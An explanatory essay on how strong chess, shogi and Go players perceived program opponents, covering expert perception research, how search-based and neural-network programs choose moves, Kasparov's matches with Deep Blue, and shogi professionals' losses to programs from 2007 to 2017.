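# How expert players perceive the minds of machine opponents in chess, shogi and Go

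## How skilled players read an opponent and how programs choose moves

Strong players of chess, shogi and Go have played against computer programs for decades, and by 2017 programs had beaten a reigning champion in each game. Many of these players later described the opponent as well as the play. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996) that he could feel and smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table" when he faced IBM's computer Deep Blue. But Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, recalled that his 2016 match with Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was "like hitting tennis against a wall", according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* (2024).

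Few people alive could judge a move better than these two players, but both remarks describe the opponent rather than a move. It is unclear whether such impressions reflect how well the program plays, how it chooses its moves, or what the player expected of it. The answer depends on what strong players perceive in a position and an opponent, and on what a program does between moves.

### The three games

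Chess is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each side starts with sixteen pieces, and captured pieces leave the board for good. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can parry. Players measure material in pawns, with a knight or bishop worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. A sacrifice is giving up material on purpose for an attack or a better position. The Elo scale measures playing strength, and a player rated 400 rating points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points.

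Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, also ends in checkmate. It is played on 81 squares with twenty pieces a side. The most relevant rule is that players keep the pieces they capture and may later, instead of moving a piece on the board, drop one on almost any empty square as their own. The board therefore does not thin out as it does in chess, and the closing stage is often a race between two attacks. Professional ranks run from 4-dan to 9-dan.

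In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured. At the end the players compare territory, the empty points that each has surrounded, and under Japanese rules they also count captured stones. White receives points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and begins with handicap stones on the board. Two stones are a slight advantage, about the same as one extra move at the start (Lantz, *Go Lives*, 2026), and nine are a very large one. Amateurs climb through kyu grades, where a lower number is better, and then dan grades. Professionals have a separate scale from 1-dan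 to 9-dan.

### What an expert sees on the board

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the classic study of chess thinking in 1946. He gave players a position and had them think aloud while they chose a move. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) summarise his finding that masters considered no more moves than weaker players, perhaps fewer, and did not look noticeably further ahead. Masters were better at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (2022) calls the work a milestone but notes that critics have faulted its small sample, statistics and choice of participants.

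De Groot found a large difference in memory between stronger and weaker players. After looking for five seconds or less at an unfamiliar position from a grandmaster game, masters and grandmasters could put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares. This ability dropped sharply below master level.

William Chase and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to repeat and explain this result. Their three subjects were a master, a Class A player (a strong club amateur) and a beginner. The master was presumably Hans Berliner, who also wrote chess programs and whom Chase and Simon thank in their paper for his "masterful performance as a subject". The positions came from published games, some from around move 21, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and others from around move 41, with 12 to 15. For comparison, the researchers made eight more boards by scattering the pieces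 of real positions at random. Subjects saw each position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory.

On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On the random boards, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real ones. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of board, so Chase and Simon attributed the master's skill to familiar arrangements of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember twenty or more pieces after a glance.

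Sixteen pieces is still well short of de Groot's 23 or 24, because some of the 1973 positions were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces and some came from games by players below master level. The master complained afterwards that certain positions looked "unreasonable". When the researchers gave the three subjects nine new positions with no exchange under way, the master's recall rose from 62 to 81 per cent. He recognised four of the nine within a second, but remembered them only slightly better than the others.

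Later work corrected parts of this picture. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled random boards better than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The effect is small. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recall about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. A small effect is expected if experts know very many small patterns, since a few of these will appear by chance even on a shuffled board. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a moderate correlation between skill and recall of random material in other fields. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* points out that masters can also recall several boards shown one after another, and that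 interrupting them with another task does little harm. Neither finding fits a short-term store of five items. *Expert Chess Memory* confirmed that chunks are psychologically real, but its masters used much larger ones than the master in the 1973 study. It also added templates, which are large structures in long-term memory, to the theory.

The core of the account survived. A master quickly and easily compares a position with a store of patterns, nearly all of them learned from human play. Researchers usually estimate that there are about 50,000 of these patterns. Chase and Simon thought this process so rapid that it was "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". If they were right, a player can strongly sense that something is off about a move before being able to say why, and the reasons they give afterward may be guesses. The same process could also produce the impression that a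 move is unnatural and that no person would play it, although the recall experiments did not test this.

### What an expert reads into the opponent

People can infer intent from very little knowledge. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes a child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game. The child treats the figure on the screen as an agent that seeks some things and avoids others, and works out from this which objects are good and which are bad. Board-game players do something similar but draw on far more knowledge.

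*Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes how strong Go players choose moves. A player judges the whole board, identifies the most valuable areas, plans how the game should develop, and then picks a move that furthers the plan. Because the opponent works in much the same way, a player benefits from inferring the opponent's plan and adjusting their own. Each move then serves as a kind of statement, and the opponent replies with the next one. An old East Asian name for Go is "hand talk". Chess players also try to read their opponents' plans. In one game of the 1996 match, Kasparov slightly changed the order of a well-known opening sequence. He wrote that a human opponent would have wondered "What's Garry up to?", decided that the change meant nothing and moved on.

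Players can read an opponent's timing, style and bearing as well as the individual moves. People tend to play obvious moves quickly and hesitate over hard ones, so their timing shows what they find difficult. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen mention that Go programs at first stood out in style for their quick local exchanges and attention to balance across the whole board, but the difference shrank as human players took up the same techniques. Before his match against AlphaGo, Lee said that he would miss the visual cues from which players gather an opponent's reactions, and he told reporters that he had "never felt so strange" before a game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* (2016). A Google programmer sat opposite him to place AlphaGo's stones, and Lee later remarked on how machine-like the man's behaviour was, according to *Korean Go master impressed by Google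 programmer playing for AI* (2016). Ten years later, at a demonstration of another Go program, Lee said, "You can clearly tell from the speed that it isn't human", as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* (2026).

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen argue that a program cannot take part in hand talk because it does not form plans as people do. In their view, a human player cannot hold this higher-level discussion with it, and its moves will keep seeming to contradict whatever plan the human has attributed to it. But they add that this may happen only because the human cannot grasp the program's plan. If so, the breakdown is evidence about the human's understanding and does not settle whether the program's moves have any long-range coherence.

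A weaker form of reading intent clearly does work on programs. Kasparov wrote that in the 1996 match, which he won, he could figure out Deep Blue's "priorities" and adjust his play, while the machine could not do the same to him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by crediting it with aims, whatever goes on inside it.

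### Search with a hand-made evaluation

The basic design of the classical chess program comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon. As Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) recount in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Shannon divided the choice of a move into search and evaluation. Deep Blue and most strong chess programs before 2017 followed this division.

The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. It cannot search to the end of the game, so it scores the last position of each line with a human-written formula. The formula adds up material, measured in pawns, and makes smaller adjustments for features such as an exposed king or weak pawns. The program then works backwards from these scores, taking its best option on each of its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the reply that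 is worst for the program. This procedure, called minimax, gives each legal move a score, and the program plays the move with the highest score.

Suppose material is level and White must choose between taking a defended pawn with a rook, making a quiet developing move, and pushing a pawn to a square where Black can capture it. A program that looks two turns ahead, one for each side, scores taking with the rook at −4, because Black's best reply is to recapture, and White has then won a pawn and lost a rook. The pawn push scores −1, because Black takes the pawn and the search stops there. The program plays the quiet move, which scores 0.

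When the program looks four turns ahead, the first two scores stay the same. But it finds that if Black takes the offered pawn, White can win it back by force and end up with a better-placed knight, which the formula scores at +0.3. If Black declines the pawn, White stands at +0.4. Black's best reply therefore leaves White at +0.3, and the program pushes the pawn. This looks like a sacrifice to a human observer, but the program counts no material as lost because the score already includes the pawn's return.

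A real program saves a lot of work by dropping hopeless lines early. Once it has calculated that the quiet move secures a score of 0, it can stop examining the rook capture as soon as it finds the recapture, because no other Black reply could make the capture worth playing. Chess programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it speeds up the search without changing its result.

### Policy and value networks with tree search

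This design worked badly for Go because the game has far more legal moves and nobody managed to write a good formula for judging which player has the better position. AlphaGo and its successors replaced the hand-made parts with neural networks, which are layers of simple units connected by strengths that training adjusts step by step. Given a position, a policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and a value network estimates the chance of winning. The first AlphaGo used separate networks for these tasks. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by self-play, combined them into one network with two outputs.

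The networks feed a Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. There the networks supply a value and a new set of probabilities. The program adds that value to the running average of every move along the path, and begins again from the top. One such pass counts as a visit. In AlphaGo Zero the rule for "most promising" is to pick the move *a* with the largest

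Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far from searching the positions after move a, P(a) is the move's probability from the policy network, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate. When time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits.

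Take a Go position with three candidate moves. Set c to 1, count a move as even (0.50) until its first visit, and assume for simplicity that every visit to a move returns the same value. The rule then gives roughly these figures:

| Move | Policy probability | Value | Visits out of 10 | Out of 100 | Out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 5 | 27 | 117 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 | 17 | 78 |
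| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 2 | 56 | 1,405 |

The program does not examine C in its first six visits. If it had to move after ten visits, it would play A, the move the policy network rates highest, but after a hundred it would play C. As in the chess example, the choice depends on how long the search runs.

In real games, a Go program's search often picks a different move from its network's first choice. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen ran KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, over four complete games, from a famous one of 1846 to an amateur game of 2020, and counted how often the search ended on the move that the network had ranked first. It did so in 53 to 64 per cent of positions, depending on the game and the version of the network, so the search changed the choice in more than a third. As a "rough but useful analogy", they compare the network's output to human intuition and the search to step-by-step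 logical thinking. The comparison fits de Groot's masters, who also began with a few good candidates and then calculated, but it provides little evidence about whether the patterns inside the network resemble a master's chunks.

A program's style also depends on what it maximises. AlphaGo and many later Go programs choose moves by the chance of winning, not the margin of victory. Once that chance reaches about 98 per cent, giving away a point or two doesn't reduce it, and the program often plays moves that do so. Human professionals count in points, and at first they took these "slack" moves for mistakes. They were right that the moves were worse in points, but wrong about the reason.

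### Judging a move and judging how it came about

Strong players are very well qualified to judge the quality of a move, such as whether it is good or loses two points, and these judgements are easy to check against the result of the game or the analysis of a stronger program. Process claims are about how or why a program chose a move, for example that it was preparing an attack, was careless, or saw ten moves ahead. Checking them takes other evidence, from the program's design, the records of its search, or measurements inside its network.

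The two worked examples show that an observer can be right about a move and wrong about how the program chose it. An observer who praised the pawn push would be right that it was a good move, but wrong to add that the program had accepted a loss of material for long-term pressure. Someone who admired the Go program's immediate feeling for C would also be wrong, because the policy network gave C a probability of one in ten and the search found it later.

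Ciancarini and Pareschi make the same point about research. Chess offers unusually exact measures of a move's strength, but these do not show how a player or program produced the move. Of the 84 studies from 2023 to 2026 that they classified, 63 dealt with the choice of a move and only 17 with planning. They warn that the risk of confusion is greater with learned systems than with classical ones, where programmers wrote the search. For instance, researchers have trained networks to play chess at grandmaster level without a search procedure, so strong moves alone do not establish that a program looked ahead.

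People who agree on what Deep Blue computed can still disagree about whether its method should count in deciding if it was intelligent. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (1997), Kasparov asked whether artificial intelligence has to copy human thinking exactly or whether people should judge it by the end result. An essay in the Washington Examiner that year took the first position, arguing that Deep Blue was not artificial intelligence, however well it played, because chess machines "simply calculate".

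Whether players see a mind in a program depends on more than how strongly it plays. *HandTalk version 94.01* (Wedd, 1994) is a review of a Go program by Nick Wedd, a 2-kyu amateur who could give it nine stones and still win. Yet HandTalk was the only program that had ever given him the impression that it knew what it was doing, and he wrote that it somehow conveyed "some intelligence". With other programs, he had learned to spot the patterns they followed blindly. HandTalk destroyed weak groups competently, and it also played a few very poor moves, "rather like a human player".

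## Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

A small team at IBM built the computer Deep Blue to play chess at the level of the world champion, and it played Garry Kasparov in two six-game matches. Kasparov won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. He lost the second, in New York in May 1997, to a faster version by 3½ to 2½. He came away from both matches with strong views about what he had played against, based largely on a handful of moves. The builders later discussed some of these moves, so we can compare what Kasparov sensed with what the machine did.

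### The pawn sacrifice of 1996

Kasparov had the black pieces in the first game of 1996. In the middle game he accepted weaknesses among his pawns in return for attacking chances. Chabris noted in *The Last Human Champion?*, a magazine account of the match, that people usually judge this kind of trade well and computers often got it wrong. On its 23rd move Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could take it. He did, and White's queen got in among his broken pawns. He threw his remaining pieces at the white king, but the attack fell short and he resigned after White's 37th move, two pawns down. It was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at the standard time limit of forty moves in two hours.

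In his 1996 article for Time, Kasparov called the pawn push "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have played it himself. He could see no forced way for White to win the pawn back, but the black pawns were loose and the black king somewhat exposed, and his instincts told him that White would probably regain the pawn and have the better position too. He did not think a computer could share this instinct. Computers judged positions mainly by counting material, and in his view they could not see the long-term effects of changes in the pawn structure. He therefore attributed the move to a new kind of intelligence.

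Kasparov soon found another explanation. He wrote that Deep Blue had calculated all the way to the recovery of the pawn "six moves later" and had never treated the move as a sacrifice.

Kasparov also called the rest of the game a masterpiece, but the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan asked how Kasparov could have played "such a horrible game". Chabris thought the truth was somewhere in between. Some of the brilliance Kasparov saw in the machine may have been due to his own poor defence.

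### How Deep Blue could find the move

Deep Blue followed the classical design of search and a hand-made evaluation, with far more computing power than any earlier chess machine. The 1996 version used about 200 chess chips and examined about 100 million positions a second, according to Chabris. With three minutes for an average move, that comes to 18 billion positions. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, gave a similar figure of 20 billion in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan's interview with the team for Scientific American three weeks after the match. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the team, said the machine looked at all possible moves to a depth of 12 ply (six moves by each side) and followed some lines further.

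A rough calculation shows why this was possible. A chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves on average. With 35 at every turn, there are 35¹², or about 3.4 billion billion, ways to play the next 12 ply, and Deep Blue would have needed over a thousand years to search them all. In the ideal case, alpha-beta pruning cuts the number to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion positions, which Deep Blue could search in 37 seconds. No real program prunes perfectly, but a full 12-ply search could fit into three minutes with time to spare.

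The spare time went into search extensions, which carry a line past the normal depth when it looks critical, for instance because it contains a run of checks or captures. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), the three main builders, named a strong emphasis on extensions as one reason for the 1997 victory, along with the complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and the hardware. By 1997 the machine had 480 chess chips, each with its own evaluation circuits. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, gave the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory have reached about a billion, but the usual figure for the whole machine is 200 million. Splitting a pruned search among many processors wastes effort, because whether one branch is worth examining often depends on results from another.

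The pawn sacrifice was well within reach of such a search, so Deep Blue did not need a feeling that the pawn would probably come back. Kasparov took the pawn, the players exchanged a pair of rooks, and three moves after the offer Deep Blue's queen captured a black pawn. That is six ply, which matches Kasparov's "six moves" if he counted each side's moves separately. Six full moves would have been at the edge of the complete search, and extensions could have covered the rest. With material level again, the formula's terms for weak pawns and an exposed king would have favoured White. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped the team with the machine's chess knowledge, so some human judgement of pawns and kings contributed to the move.

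This explanation is convincing, although nobody could confirm it in every detail. During the interview, an IBM press officer suggested that the team explain Deep Blue's moves in the first game. Campbell replied that this was hard after a search of 20 billion positions. The machine printed only its principal line, the moves it rated best for both sides. Kasparov does not explain in his article how he learned about the calculation.

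Kasparov asked whether a computer makes an "intelligent" move if it plays the one he would have played "for completely different reasons". The reasons were rather similar. Kasparov judged by instinct that White would regain the pawn and have the better position, and Deep Blue's search gave the same result. He recognised a type of position in which such sacrifices tend to work, while Deep Blue went through the replies.

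Later in the game, Kasparov was threatening checkmate, but Deep Blue went on taking pawns because its search had found no successful attack. This might have looked like courage. Tan said a human player would have been scared, but the computer had seen every move and was one step ahead. "You can't bluff it," Campbell added.

### Weird, inefficient and inflexible

Kasparov's remark about sensing a new intelligence is famous, but his article ends more cautiously. He thought he had seen "some signs of intelligence", though of a weird, inefficient and inflexible kind, and he expected to stay ahead for a few more years. He had good reason to expect this, since he had noticed that the computer played without a plan when it could not win material or attack the king. In the last five games he tried to avoid giving it any concrete goal to calculate toward.

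The results supported Kasparov's view. He won the second game, drew the next two and offered a draw on move 23 of the fifth. The IBM team refused, and Deep Blue immediately began playing weak moves. In the sixth game it ended up a pawn ahead, but its pieces could hardly move. Viswanathan Anand, who had challenged Kasparov for the title the year before, said afterwards that he would take his own "five positions per second any day". Chabris, who understood well how the machine worked, wrote that it played the last game "almost as though it was disheartened".

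Kasparov's theory that the computer drifted in certain positions is better evidence about Deep Blue than his sense, in the first game, of a new intelligence. The theory helped him choose what kind of position to aim for, and the machine then played badly in such positions. His sense of a new intelligence gave him nothing to use against the machine, and he dropped the idea once he had heard about the machine's calculation.

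### The argument over intelligence

Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's adviser on computers and a founder of the chess software company ChessBase, said that "mere tactics are translating into strategy" as Deep Blue searched deeper. He called it a weird form of intelligence that you could feel and smell, in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Kasparov used almost the same words, but the two men had very likely discussed it, so their impressions are hardly independent.

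Herbert Simon, who had studied the memory of chess masters with William Chase, agreed with Friedel. He held that human thought consists of a great capacity for recognition and selective search. Deep Blue had some of each, since its evaluation was sophisticated and it discarded useless lines. Simon was happy to call what it did thinking. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He now admitted that he had expected selectivity to achieve this, but brute force had done so.

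That admission weakens his case somewhat. Deep Blue did discard most lines, but by comparing scores, whereas a master never examines most moves. Simon could reply that this is a difference of proportion, and he did say that Deep Blue mixed the same ingredients as people in a different ratio.

The philosopher John Searle called this baloney. He said chess was mathematically "a trivial game" because every position has a best move and the players can see everything. To him, a machine that found such moves was no more important than a pocket calculator, and it could not have human intelligence without consciousness. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had earlier treated chess as a creative activity, changed his mind about the game. "I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." In his view, Deep Blue could play chess without deep thinking, much as an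 aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

Deep Blue's builders sided with the sceptics, at least in public. "This chess project is not AI," Tan told Horgan. He thought people call a problem AI until they understand it, and then it becomes computation. Joseph Hoane, another builder, said techniques that tried to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". Campbell did not think playing chess had any bearing on whether computers can think.

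Kasparov took a position between the two camps. Chabris reports that Kasparov thought the vast search had turned "quantity into quality", so that the computer achieved by calculation some of what people achieve by intuition. This describes the machine's strength well. The computer chess experts David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that each extra ply of search adds 50 to 70 Elo points, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. With enough extra ply, the same procedure will produce moves that used to require judgement. The disagreement was about whether to count that as intelligence, and knowing more about the machine would not have settled it.

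### The rook move of 1997

Playing White, Kasparov won the first game of the rematch on 3 May 1997. Near the end, two of his pawns were advancing side by side towards the far edge of the board, where a pawn can become a queen. Deep Blue could have prolonged the game by giving check with a rook. Instead, it moved the rook to White's back row, where the rook neither gave check nor stopped the pawns. The game ended after Kasparov advanced a pawn once more.

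One explanation for why such a strong program would play a move like that was that it had searched far enough ahead to calculate that the check would lose as well. This was a reasonable guess, because a program that has found a forced checkmate after one move will choose almost any other. Establishing what the check leads to also takes a long analysis. In the annotated game in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, one line after the check runs from move 44 to move 60.

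The writer Nate Silver made the story famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In his telling, which Boyd (2015) quotes, Kasparov decided that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence", and it badly shook his confidence. But Campbell told Silver that the move had come from a bug, in which the program was unable to select a move and picked one at random.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, had already described the bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), though few people seem to have noticed. The forum user BB+ quoted the passage in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. Hsu wrote that the same bug had earlier made Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version of the machine, throw away a pawn in a training match, and that Deep Blue had intended to play the rook check. This does not quite fit Campbell's account, in which the program failed to select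 a move. Perhaps the search had settled on the check and the bug then interfered, but Silver's version of the story does not suggest this.

The bug is fairly well attested. Two of the builders described it, one of them in print within about five years, and Hsu mentioned that it had also occurred in an earlier game. Both were on the IBM team, but they had little to gain from admitting a programming error. If they are right, anyone who saw deep foresight in the rook move was wrong about what caused it.

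The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. The idea that it unsettled him comes from Silver and Campbell, and Kasparov rejects it, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga's 2007 thesis on the match, reports that he said after the game that the computer had played just as he expected. That remark doesn't support Silver's account, though a shaken player might say the same in public.

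Later retellings have confused the two games. In a 2012 article for Wired, Finley quoted Seirawan's praise for "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", and then attributed that move to the bug. But Deep Blue was about to lose when it played the odd rook move. Seirawan's description fits the second game, where Deep Blue had the better position. Nobody has shown that a bug was involved in that game.

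### The pawns that Deep Blue left alone

The second game upset Kasparov most. By Deep Blue's 16th move, chains of pawns had blocked much of the board. Players believed computers were weak in these closed positions, because there is little to attack and plans take a long time to work. Yet Deep Blue kept playing good moves and gradually gained the advantage. Kasparov then offered a pawn. He expected the machine to take it, which would have made his pieces more active, but it left the pawn and continued its attack.

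Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov as writing after the match that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage and shown "a very human sense of danger". Hoekenga writes that this seemed "eerily human" to Kasparov and to many of those watching. Kasparov compared Deep Blue's 36th move to the "hand of God". The phrase could suggest either a miracle or a foul, because football fans know it from a goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand in 1986.

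Deep Blue surprised Kasparov in 1996 by giving up a pawn and in 1997 by declining to take one. Both times he was relying on the rule that computers favor material over other advantages. The rule was roughly true of the programs he knew, but only because they did not search far enough ahead or gave too little weight to anything besides material.

Ordinary search can produce a refusal of this kind. In an invented example, a program playing White can either take a pawn or make a quiet move. A short search scores the capture at +1.0 and the quiet move at +0.6. A deeper search then finds that the opponent's queen becomes active near White's king after the capture. If the formula deducts 0.6 for that, the capture is worth only +0.4, and the program plays the quiet move. This looks like caution to an observer, and in a sense it is, since the formula penalises an exposed king. The example shows only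 that the refusal did not require a human-like sense of danger or a human helper.

Kasparov thought that his position was hopeless and resigned. The next day, fans who had followed the match on the internet showed that he could have drawn, so Deep Blue had played less well than he believed. Campbell theorized on UALR Public Radio (2014) that Kasparov overrated the machine after the odd rook move and so missed the draw. It is doubtful that the rook move had this effect, for the reasons above. It is more plausible that overrating the machine led him to miss the draw, since a player who trusts the opponent's calculation has less reason to look for a mistake in it. But tired players also resign drawn positions against other people, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

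### The suspicion of human help

Kasparov began to suspect human interference during the second game. He asked for printouts of the computer's analysis, but IBM refused to provide them during the match. Benjamin later explained that nobody would expect a human opponent to reveal the lines he had considered in the middle of a match. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov chose an opening he had not used since 1982, played his moves in the wrong order and resigned after 19 moves. At the press conference he again complained of strange, even unexplainable moves. In a later documentary he described how a person might have helped Deep Blue.

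Hoekenga found no real evidence for Kasparov's suspicion that someone had influenced a move during play. Some human involvement was open. People chose the openings and decided about draws and resignations, and in 1996 the team was allowed to change the program between games. Kasparov was suspicious mainly because the moves in the second game of the 1997 match looked too human for a machine, but he had thought the same about the pawn sacrifice of 1996 and had then accepted that the machine had calculated it. IBM's secrecy also made him suspicious. Before the first match, he had assumed that a whole team of grandmasters was preparing Deep Blue, when in fact Benjamin had only two part-time helpers.

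It is not clear when Kasparov got the records he wanted. Hoekenga writes that IBM gave him printouts the day after the match ended. According to a twentieth-anniversary article in The Conversation, IBM withheld the detailed logs until after it had decommissioned the machine. The two accounts may refer to different documents. IBM's refusal to play a third match did nothing to ease the suspicions.

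Even after he had the printouts, Kasparov complained that they listed the lines Deep Blue had considered but not why it chose one of them. For a program of this type, there may be little more to record, since it has no separate plan beyond the lines, the scores and the formula. A log can still help investigate human interference by showing whether the search arrived at the move the operator played. According to The Conversation, later analysis of the logs found that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes. That fits the missed draw better than Kasparov's view of the game, though a hidden grandmaster could also have made mistakes.

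If Deep Blue had chosen a different move when run again on the same position, that would not have proved that anyone had interfered. Hsu had told Horgan in 1996 that the machine might behave differently on a second run, even with the same hardware and software, because its processors worked in parallel.

### Kasparov's later views

In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. The remark, quoted by Hoekenga, helps explain his reactions in both matches. If chess at his level takes a whole human mind, a machine that plays an excellent move must have acquired something like a mind or had help from a person.

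He later gave up this idea. In 2017 he published *Deep Thinking*, a book about machine intelligence and human creativity. In an article that year, he wrote that Deep Blue "didn't understand chess, or even know it was playing chess", but played it very well (Kasparov, 2017). This was only a partial reversal, because he had already written in 1996 that computers don't understand the game. He had also written then that he saw signs of intelligence in Deep Blue, but by 2017 he had found a way to explain its strength without attributing intelligence to it.

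In 2026 the journalist Damir Marusic interviewed Kasparov for the Washington Post. Marusic summarized *Deep Thinking* as arguing that human and machine intelligence differ in kind as well as degree, and asked whether recent developments had made Kasparov reconsider. Kasparov replied that the past six months had made him feel increasingly that he had been right. He said that the pioneers of AI had imagined machines that reproduced human thinking, but that progress had come mainly from an enormous growth in computing power. The exchange appears in *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), Skai.gr's Greek version of the interview.

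Kasparov now considers chess an easy task for computers. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) quotes him as saying that computation and chess "turn out to be relatively easy for machines", while walking or recognising a face is hard to automate. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. On this view, playing wonderful chess is very little evidence that a computer has a mind, and a player has no need to suspect one behind a wonderful move. Friedel, who had once been able to smell the intelligence in Deep Blue, commented that he too had made some daring predictions about AI and had been very wrong.

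In 1996 Kasparov asked whether the intelligence of an action depends on who or what takes it, and wrote that he did not have time to answer. Thirty years later he told Marusic that he still could not say definitively what intelligence is, and that the people who prophesy superintelligence can't either.

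## Professional shogi players against programs, 2007 to 2017

Shogi professionals first faced programs as strong as themselves more than ten years after chess players did. Kasparov sensed a new intelligence in Deep Blue and later suspected a human helper, whereas the shogi players mostly remarked on what they thought the programs lacked, above all fear.

Few professionals had expected to lose to a program. In 1996 a shogi yearbook asked them when a computer would beat a professional. Many answered that it would never happen, and one said not for a hundred years. Habu Yoshiharu, who held all seven major titles that year, answered 2015. Ino Ren (2023) recounts the survey in *AI／ロボットの倫理と哲学*, drawing on Habu's 2017 book on artificial intelligence.

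### The matches

In March 2007 Watanabe Akira, holder of the Ryuo title, played an even game against Bonanza, a program by the chemist Hoki Kunihito. Watanabe won, but the game was close until Bonanza made a mistake near the end. Kimura Kazuki, a 9-dan professional, recalled in his lecture *人工知能について思うこと* (2018) that this was when he first realised a professional might lose. Such games were rare. In 2005 the Japan Shogi Association had forbidden its players to face programs in public without permission, partly to protect their reputation and partly to save the contest for a big sponsored event.

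In October 2010 Shimizu Ichiyo, the leading woman professional, lost to the system Akara 2010. Yonenaga Kunio, the association's president and a retired champion, lost to the program Bonkras in 2012, in the first Denosen match. He opened with a very odd king move. Kimura thought Yonenaga was trying to lead the program away from the games it had learned from.

In 2013 five professionals played five programs. In the second game Sato Shinichi lost to Ponanza, written by Yamamoto Issei. The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013) called this the first public loss by an active professional, presumably leaving out women professionals because they have separate ranks. The anthropologist Kubo Akinori counts ten wins for the programs, five losses and a draw by the end of the 2015 series in *揺れ動くアナロジー* (2016), an essay on shifting analogies between people and machines.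 Ponanza then beat Yamasaki Takayuki in 2016 and won both games against Sato Amahiko, the reigning Meijin, in 2017.

Professionals were slow to accept how strong the programs had become. In 2014 Kimura heard Iida Hiroyuki, a professional turned computer scientist, say that a program could give current professionals a rook and still win. Kimura thought that programs and professionals were about level, or at most that the truth lay somewhere between that and Iida's claim. Iida may have exaggerated, but Kimura's estimate was too low. He later noticed that Ponanza had won all its games since 2013, and admitted that he hadn't wanted to see it. Sugimura Tatsuya, who develops the program Suisho, wrote in *Shogi* (2022) that it beats the 2017 version of Ponanza more than 99 per cent of the time.

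### What people sensed in the programs

People who encountered these programs sometimes felt a mind or will in them. More often they found certain moves odd, or felt that the programs had no mind or will.

The clearest reports of sensing a mind in a program come from people who were not playing for a title or a reputation. According to a book review in the bulletin of a Japanese embedded-systems association (JASA, 2017), Ponanza's developer wrote that he had even come to sense intelligence in artificial intelligence once it included machine learning. Ponanza improved so fast that even he felt uneasy.

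The public saw several minds in Akara 2010, which combined four programs that voted on each move. Matsubara Hitoshi, who was in charge of the computer side, writes in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* that people complained that four against one was unfair and that Shimizu should have had three colleagues to consult. He had not expected this, since to him software naturally consists of several parts, but the public had treated each program as a person.

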